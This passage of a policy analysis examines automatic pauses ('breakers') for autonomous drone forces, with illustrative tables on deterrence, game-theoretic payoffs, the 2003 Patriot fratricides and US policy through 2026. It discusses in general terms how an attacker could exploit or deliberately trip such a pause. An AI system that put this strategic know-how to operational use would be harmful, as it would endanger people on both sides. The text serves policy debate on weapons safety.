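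The reply about tactical defeats works when the loss is a few drones or a patrol boat, but not when one quick battle decides the whole dispute, as may happen in a dispute over an island. A rival could also conclude from a series of small victories that limited attacks are worthwhile. The three authors write that their approach "ensures" that a skirmish does not quickly become a broader war, but no pause can ensure this if the other side keeps attacking. Their trade-off is reasonable for losses that the defender can reverse, so designers would have to set the breaker differently for different places.

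### Four kinds of pause

The landing-craft example can show how much different pauses would weaken the defense. Suppose now that the 40 craft may be either invading or on an exercise and due to turn back. The drones open fire in both cases, and commanders need four minutes to find out which it is. They then call off the drones if it is an exercise, or let them continue at full speed if it is an invasion. The attacker still needs to land 15 craft.

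| Design | Craft sunk by mistake in an exercise | Craft landed in an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 10 |
| Halt everything for four minutes | 0 | 16 |
| Halt offence only, treating fire at the craft as offence | 0 | 16 |
| Halt offence only, treating fire at the craft as defence | 6 | 10 |
| Slow to half speed for four minutes | 3 | 13 |
| Require renewed orders every six minutes | 6 | 10 |

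Halting everything prevents the mistake but loses the island. It also switches off the missile defences of nearby ships, so the damage in an invasion would be greater than the table shows. The closest real example is the Patriot batteries that US commanders in effect took offline in 2003. CNAS considers the loss of trust after the accidents even more damaging than the accidents themselves. A narrower safeguard that prevented such accidents might therefore leave a force with more working weapons.

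A pause that halts only offensive action keeps the missile defences running, but whether it protects the island depends on how designers classify fire at the landing craft. The boats are still offshore and have not shot at anyone, so software might classify an attack on them as offensive, though the islanders would consider it defensive. Designers could draw a line around the island and treat anything that crosses it as a target for defensive fire. This would protect the island, but a navy on exercise might cross the line by accident.

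Slowing down is the only design here that reduces the mistaken sinkings and still defeats the invasion, though by a small margin. An attacker would need 45 craft to land 15 against drones with no pause, 42 against drones that slowed down, and 39 against drones that halted. An attacker who knew about the slowdown could win by adding two craft. The defender could offset the slowdown with about 11% more drones, or a full halt with 25% more. A pause can therefore preserve denial if the defender is willing to pay for a larger force.

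People also have to use the extra time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that in one of the 2003 Patriot accidents, the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it and did nothing. Slowing the drones would be just as useless if commanders waited for the software to classify the craft as invading or not.

The table assumes that communications work, so requiring renewed orders makes no difference there. If communications fail and there is no pause, the drones sink 30 craft by mistake, since nobody can call them off. Drones that need renewed orders stop after six minutes and sink nine. But in an invasion, an attacker who jammed the links from the start would land 31 craft instead of ten. Like the bombers' turning points and the time limits in the 2023 directive, the design suits an attack on a distant port much better than the defence of an island, because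 the attack can wait.

A still narrower pause would stop individual shots. The Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that can pause an engagement when sensors detect civilians or the symbols on a humanitarian site. Such pauses would weaken deterrence very little because the rest of the force could keep fighting. But they could not stop two groups of armed drones from escalating over an empty stretch of sea.

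For most forces, the best automatic pause would probably stop strikes on the other side's territory but let defensive fire continue, at a reduced rate if the defender has enough weapons to still defend itself at that rate. Punishing the attacker can wait, and the defender keeps most of its ability to deny the attacker a quick victory.

### Announcing or hiding a pause

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that keeping automatic retaliation secret seems to defeat its purpose. Keeping an automatic pause secret, however, can help preserve deterrence, because an enemy who does not know that the defender's drones may stop has no reason to think an attack is more likely to succeed.

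A country might not be able to keep an automatic pause secret. Chambers and colleagues consider a president who privately rules out quick nuclear use in some situations while keeping public policy vague, and they see a significant risk that adversaries would find out. Thousands of officers, engineers and contractors might know about a pause built into a whole drone fleet, and everyone else would learn of it the first time it was triggered in public.

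A rival could also misread a hidden pause that was meant to avoid a war. If a navy's drones suddenly stop firing, the other side may think that its jamming has worked or that the drones have run out of ammunition, and either belief would encourage it to press on. It may also think that a larger attack is coming, which might frighten it into striking first.

To deter or reassure, a government could say publicly that it has a breaker, that its defences will keep working, and that its forces will resume fire if an attack continues. It could keep the exact trigger secret so that an attacker couldn't exploit it. It is harder to decide how much to say about the length of the pause. Publishing a maximum of 30 seconds might discourage an attacker who hoped for longer, but publishing a maximum of an hour would help an attacker.

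Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about his delayed option, because it assures them that killing the president would not prevent a response. A state has less to gain from publicizing a drone force's pause unless that pause also ends in an assured response. Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, would give states a regular forum for sharing information about autonomous forces. They could use it to explain in peacetime what a pause would look like, but a rival would still have to decide whether to believe them.

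### When restraint reassures a rival

A rival may attack because it expects to be punished even if it holds back. Lonergan warns that machine speed can remove the reassurance that restraint will spare it, if nobody can halt a punishment once it begins. A rival that has pulled back its forces, or whose drone fired by mistake, then has little reason to avoid further fighting.

The invented raid from the start of this section shows when a pause could help. Without a pause, the raid is worth −70 to the rival, so the rival would normally hold back. But suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender's machines will strike even if it holds back, causing a loss of 80. Holding back is then worth −72, so the rival attacks. If a pause lowers that estimate to 30%, holding back is worth −24. The pause also lowers the chance of a response to the raid from 90% to 63%, which raises the raid's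 value to −43. Holding back is now better, so the pause has strengthened deterrence.

When the rival's aim is to seize territory, the same pause makes attacking worth −3. If the rival would lose 40 from an unprovoked strike, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of such a strike is below about 8%. Reassurance therefore helps most when the rival is frightened and has little to gain by attacking, and it can do little to stop a rival who badly wants the island.

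Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a more extreme problem, in which other countries fear that advanced AI will give the United States enough power to threaten their survival. To the objection that reassuring these countries is a concession, they reply that it would also protect the United States by making a preventive attack less likely. As a precedent, they cite Cold War decisions to design US nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. They do not discuss automatic pauses, but their argument applies to a breaker that gives up a small military advantage to make a frightened rival less likely to shoot first.

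Patell and Guest also explain that promises of restraint are hard to believe because an aggressive government can make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it later, and a peaceful government may get new leaders or change its mind. A rival would have both worries about an automatic pause that its owner could disable. Patell and Guest find reassurance more feasible when rivals are uncertain about a country's power and intentions, because reassurance only has to reduce the rivals' fear enough to keep them from attacking.

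A promise to pause can reveal more about a state's intentions, depending on what the pause halts. A pause in strikes on foreign territory hinders an invader more than a defender, because an invader needs to keep attacking before the other side can recover. A state that visibly built such a pause into its forces, and kept it connected during exercises, would give some evidence that it did not plan a surprise invasion. The evidence would be much weaker if the state could remove the pause with an overnight software update.

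The rival also needs a reason to stop once fighting has begun. A breaker could extend its pause for as long as the other side held its fire, and end it early if the attacks continued. Both sides would then benefit from stopping, provided their sensors could detect that the other had stopped. The breaker would have to allow a few shots so that a single stray drone didn't end the pause, but an attacker might exploit this by continuing to fire slowly.

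## Whether a state would adopt an automatic pause on its own

A breaker that reassures a rival may still lead its owner to lose a battle, and if the rival has no breaker, the owner takes that risk alone. Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose solving this with a treaty that binds both sides. Until governments sign one, each has to decide without knowing what its rivals will do. A state might still adopt a breaker on its own, depending on how well the breaker works when only one side has it and how much the other side can gain from it.

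### When pausing alone pays

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build an automatic pause into their forces. Each would lose 100 in a runaway exchange. The yearly chance of such an exchange is 10% if neither state adopts a pause, q if only one does, and zero if both do. If only one state adopts a pause, it loses A and its rival gains A. These numbers are illustrative.

If neither state pauses, each expects to lose 10 a year, which is 10% of 100. If both pause, neither loses anything. If only one pauses, it expects to lose 100 × q + A, while its rival loses 100 × q but gains A.

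| q | A | Result for a state that pauses alone | Result for the rival that does not pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | −8 | −2 | Both pause |
| 5% | 8 | −13 | +3 | Neither pauses |
| 2% | 4 | −6 | +2 | One pauses and the other exploits it |
| 8% | 4 | −12 | −4 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to |

When q is 5% and A is 3, a state whose rival does not pause loses 8 by pausing and 10 by not pausing. If the rival does pause, the state loses 0 by pausing and 2 by not pausing. Pausing is better either way, so neither state needs a treaty to do so.

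Raising A to 8 reverses both comparisons. If its rival does not pause, a state now loses 13 by pausing and 10 by not pausing. If its rival does pause, the state gains 3 by exploiting the pause and loses nothing by pausing too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither state pauses and each loses 10, although both would lose nothing if they could hold each other to a pause.

When q is 2% and A is 4, one state's pause removes most of the danger for both. A state that expects its rival to hold out should pause, because losing 6 is better than losing 10. But if it expects the rival to pause, it does better by holding out and gaining 2. This is Schelling's game of chicken again, and a state that convinces its rival it will never pause can benefit from the rival's restraint.

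When q is 8% and A is 4, a state that pauses alone loses 12, compared with 10 if neither state pauses. But if its rival has paused, a state loses 4 by not pausing and nothing by pausing too. Both states would therefore be willing to pause if each trusted the other to do so.

Two inequalities cover all four outcomes. Pausing alone pays when

A < 10 − 100 × q,

and joining a rival's pause pays when

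A < 100 × q.

The value of q depends mostly on how the rival's software behaves when the other side stops shooting. If the software fires only in reply to incoming fire, one side's pause ends the exchange and q is close to zero. If it keeps attacking a target that has gone quiet, q may be close to 10%. The value of A depends on what a few minutes of unanswered fire could win. That fire would win very little along an empty border, but it might be enough to land troops on a disputed island. The same two states could therefore have good reason to pause in one place but not another.

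Governments don't know either number and have to act on guesses. A government that overestimates A may refuse a pause that would have benefited it.

### Protection from one's own weapons

The model leaves out accidents that involve no enemy. Suppose a pause also saves a state M a year by stopping its weapons from hitting friendly forces. Without that saving, when q is 5% and A is 8, pausing leaves the state 3 worse off than not pausing, whatever the rival does. If M is more than 3, pausing becomes the better choice either way, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

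The Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest that M can be large. In the first, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between the plane's detection and the missile's impact.

The Army then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without first taking a deliberate step. Later, a tactical director supervising several units told them to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant this only as preparation, but the change automatically started an engagement, and a missile destroyed an American F/A-18. In a study of the Patriot that ARI cites, John Hawley concluded that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

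Standby was a pause that people ordered, and it failed when they lifted it. An automatic pause could fail the same way if weapons kept their targets in memory and fired as soon as the pause ended. The futures exchange avoided a similar problem in 2010 by letting traders cancel orders during its halt. An automatic military pause would need to cancel every pending engagement and make the system reassess each target before firing.

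The loss of trust that took the Patriot out of service could have been more damaging than the accidents, as Scharre believes, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a battery has a 10% chance each week of an accident that would put it out of service for three weeks, or 504 hours. It then loses about 50 hours of service, on average, for each week it operates. A breaker that prevents a tenth of the accidents saves about five of those hours, while wrongly halting the battery for one hour a week.

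However, a breaker is most likely to trip when the sky is full of aircraft and missiles, which is also when the battery is most needed. In 2003 the United States could do without much of its air defence because the Iraqi air force was not flying. It could not have switched off the Patriot so readily against a stronger opponent. In such a war, a narrow safeguard that kept most of the system working would have been more useful, but a false trip would also have done more harm.

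Militaries have paid for protection from their own weapons without asking rivals to do the same. The United States did so when it put locks on its nuclear weapons and when it repaired the Gettysburg's combat system.

ARI's case for a five-second minimum for human decisions also appeals to a state's self-interest. ARI argues that people with less than about three seconds cannot form a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven. These figures come partly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the road. A radar operator's task is different, so the exact figure is doubtful. The delay would also apply before each engagement and would not reveal that two forces were escalating together.

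ARI wants Congress to act soon because safeguards become harder to add once a weapon is in service. By then the programme has political supporters, and units have planned around the weapon. The slow installation of nuclear locks lends some support to this argument.

### Commanders' wish for control

Horowitz argues that many predictions of dangerous automation assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Militaries test their weapons because they want them to work, and leaders want to make decisions about escalation themselves. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he liked "the man in the loop" when discussing the planned B-21 bomber. The United States decided against an uncrewed version.

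A commander who wants control has a reason to want a way to stop the force, but not necessarily an automatic pause, which would stop it without the commander's decision. An off switch can stop the same weapons and leaves that decision to the commander.

An off switch works only if somebody notices the problem and uses it. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants monitored a system, some with the help of a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right. An operator watching an automated weapon could easily make both mistakes.

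An automatic pause with a manual override is a possible compromise. The force would stop by default, so nobody would have to recognize a runaway within seconds. A commander who was sure that the attack was real could restart the force at once. But if commanders routinely overrode every pause, the system would give them almost no protection.

Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may like robotic forces, because a few loyal officers could run them from a central post. Such a ruler would probably welcome a central off switch, which could stop mutinous units. An automatic pause might be less welcome, because it could halt the ruler's own guards while they were fighting off a coup.

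The timing of an offer to pause may matter as much as its terms. In Horowitz's model, a military often trusts a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. An overconfident military will see no need for a breaker. One that has lost confidence may withdraw the weapon, as happened with the Patriot, or refuse to buy more. Only a military with a fair idea of how often its weapons fail can judge what a breaker is worth. Armed forces may adopt breakers only after an accident, just as stock exchanges adopted theirs after a crash.

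### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz's other reason to expect restraint is that a nuclear-armed state confident it could retaliate after a first strike has little need to risk a machine's mistake to launch faster. He therefore expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. They would also be less willing to promise that a person will always make the decision to launch.

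American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in core nuclear tasks, as the argument predicts. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin described an underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear warhead. Analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also discussed nuclear-armed uncrewed bombers.

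Russia is interested in automation even though its large nuclear force ought to make it feel secure. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional weapons, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliation only partly determines how much a state automates.

AI might also lower a state's confidence by helping an enemy combine data from drones and other sensors to find missile submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. At sea, such a strike would require a vast number of sensors and better batteries. On land, an attacker would have to locate every launcher at once, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Even with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it would have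 less than an 8% chance of destroying them all.

A secure nuclear force limits the worst that a rival could do by exploiting an automatic pause on a state's conventional weapons. The rival might win a battle but could not disarm the state. This is a good reason to accept a pause that keeps automated weapons away from nuclear command posts, but a much weaker reason to accept one that might lose a small island, because few governments would threaten nuclear war to get it back.

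### Competition in speed

The main pressure against pausing is the belief that the faster force will win. ARI reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and related memos call for adopting AI at "wartime speed". China's armed forces are pursuing their own programme of what they call the "intelligentization" of warfare.

The United States is also reorganizing its forces around uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a one-year timetable for bringing the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers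 if Congress does not act. The mission statement quoted in the article covers scale, cost and lasting combat power, but not safeguards.

A military can adopt weapons quickly and still require them to pause in combat. A breaker that halts attacks for 30 seconds delays the purchase of a drone only by the time it takes to design and test the breaker. Scharre, writing for CNAS, supports the Pentagon's emphasis on speed but thinks that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture hold back AI much more than ethical rules do. If he is right, leaving out a breaker would do little to speed up adoption. The new command could also make a breaker easier to introduce, since a single headquarters could require the same mechanism in every service's drones.

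Haste is more dangerous when it reduces testing, because a military that has not tested its weapons cannot know how often an automatic pause should trigger. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

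The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is another obstacle. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade the AI systems that American forces depend on, or prevent their use. The rule appears to be aimed mostly at suppliers, since it mentions contract clauses. But opponents of automatic pauses could still cite it, because an enemy who learned how to trip a breaker could temporarily disable American weapons.

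Parts of the same memorandum could help a breaker's supporters. It calls for research into making AI systems controllable, for common testing methods, and for a range where agencies can test AI for national security. A military could use the range to find out how often a breaker tripped by mistake and whether skilled opponents could set it off.

### Pledges, off switches and automatic pauses

Most of the promises governments have made about military AI would not stop a flash war. A human-control pledge reserves a decision for people, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. If two drone fleets began to fight by mistake, a pledge about nuclear weapons might keep the fighting from becoming nuclear, but it would not stop the drones. An off switch would stop them only if somebody used it in time, whereas an automatic pause would stop them without waiting for anyone.

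The nuclear pledges are the clearest. In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States set out their position in a paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Biden–Xi agreement of November 2024 covers China too. Horowitz lists all four countries, but not Russia, as examples of states that have ruled out giving AI a key role in nuclear decisions.

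These pledges fit leaders' reluctance to give up control, and a state that never planned to automate its launch decisions loses little by making them. They are therefore weak evidence that a state would accept a limit on drones or missile defences, where automation offers a larger advantage.

For conventional weapons, governments mostly promise human judgement or responsibility in general terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares several of these standards. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Arms Control Association notes that the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. None of these phrases specifies when a weapon should stop firing.

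The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, goes a little further. It calls for states to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but not for a mechanism that does so automatically. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, but China and Russia were not among the original endorsers.

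*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets American rules for autonomous weapons and aims to reduce both the chance of failures and the harm they do. Its time and area limits come closest to an automatic pause, but they apply to one weapon at a time and could not stop two fleets from escalating.

NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

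NSPM-11 requires military AI to be controllable, and defines control as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An automatic pause would meet this definition, but so would an off switch used by a human operator. A single sentence in the memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. A rival deciding whether to rely on an American policy of restraint would have to consider that the next president might rescind it the same way.

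Legislation would be harder to undo. The draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and end an operation. It would also require "fail-safe mechanisms". The committee uses this term for ways to return a weapon to manual control, not for ways to make it hold back when its communications links fail. The draft forbids the use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate Senate bill would have done. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

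| Measure | Kind of restraint | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American nuclear pledge, 2022 | Human-control pledge | None; each government can change its policy |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human-control pledge | None; Biden has since left office |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Responsible use, including an off switch | None |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Human judgement, with limits on each weapon | Binding within the Pentagon, which can revise it |
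| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Off switch and a ban on AI launch decisions | Only if it becomes law |

None of these measures requires an automatic pause of a whole force, though a state could have built one without announcing it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's special review. If the Pentagon won't discuss even that, its public silence about breakers is little evidence of whether it has any.

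### What a rival can check

Satellite images can show missile silos or the number of drones on an airfield, but not whether a drone has a breaker. Horowitz points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is, and that it is hard to convince a rival that a software error was an accident. A state could let inspectors read its code, but they might learn how to trip the breaker or find other weaknesses. They might also learn how to make their own country's weapons more reliable. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially wary of this with China.

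How sure a state needs to be that its rival will pause depends on its situation. When q is 8% and A is 4, it should pause if it thinks the chance is more than one in three. At exactly one in three, its average loss is 8 whether it pauses (two-thirds of 12) or not (one-third of 4 plus two-thirds of 10). Partial evidence that the other will pause could therefore be enough to get both sides to pause.

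When q is 2% and A is 4, a state should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is below two in three. Proof that the rival had installed a breaker would therefore give the state a reason not to install one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where q is 5% and A is 8, a state gains 3 a year by exploiting its rival's pause, so evidence that the rival has paused is not enough to make it pause too. It also needs to fear the consequences of cheating. Suppose both sides start with breakers, and if one finds out that the other has disconnected its breaker, it disconnects its own for good. Both then lose 10 a year. Over ten years, cheating benefits a state only if it goes unnoticed for at least eight. Even a fairly slow system for catching cheats could therefore protect an agreement, unless a state expected to win a decisive war before anyone noticed.

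Much of the useful evidence would come from how weapons behave. States could invite observers to exercises in which an automatic pause takes effect, or warn one another before they deploy new autonomous forces. Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would encourage such exchanges, although he thinks the Cold War agreement it is modeled on reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

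A real clash might reveal more than an exercise, because the rival's own sensors would record when the shooting stopped. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a fleet has a working breaker. Suppose also that a fleet with a breaker stops firing within seconds in 70% of runaways, while a fleet without one stops that quickly in only 10%, perhaps because it has lost sight of its targets. If the rival sees the fleet stop within seconds, it should raise its estimate to about 64%. In the case where the rival needs a one in three chance that the fleet has a working breaker before it will pause too, a single incident could be enough to persuade it.

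Records could help explain such an incident afterwards. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to keep data on how autonomous weapons choose their targets, and to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would be for American use, but a government could show some of them to a rival. The rival might suspect forgery, though it could at least compare the times of the shots with its own radar data.

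Horowitz thinks the easiest safety measures to share would be modern equivalents of coded locks for nuclear weapons, which make a weapon safer without making it more capable, but he admits it is unclear how this would work for AI. A breaker could be one such measure. Rivals that used a common design would know what the other side's pause looked like, but they would also know a good deal about how to trip the other side's breaker.
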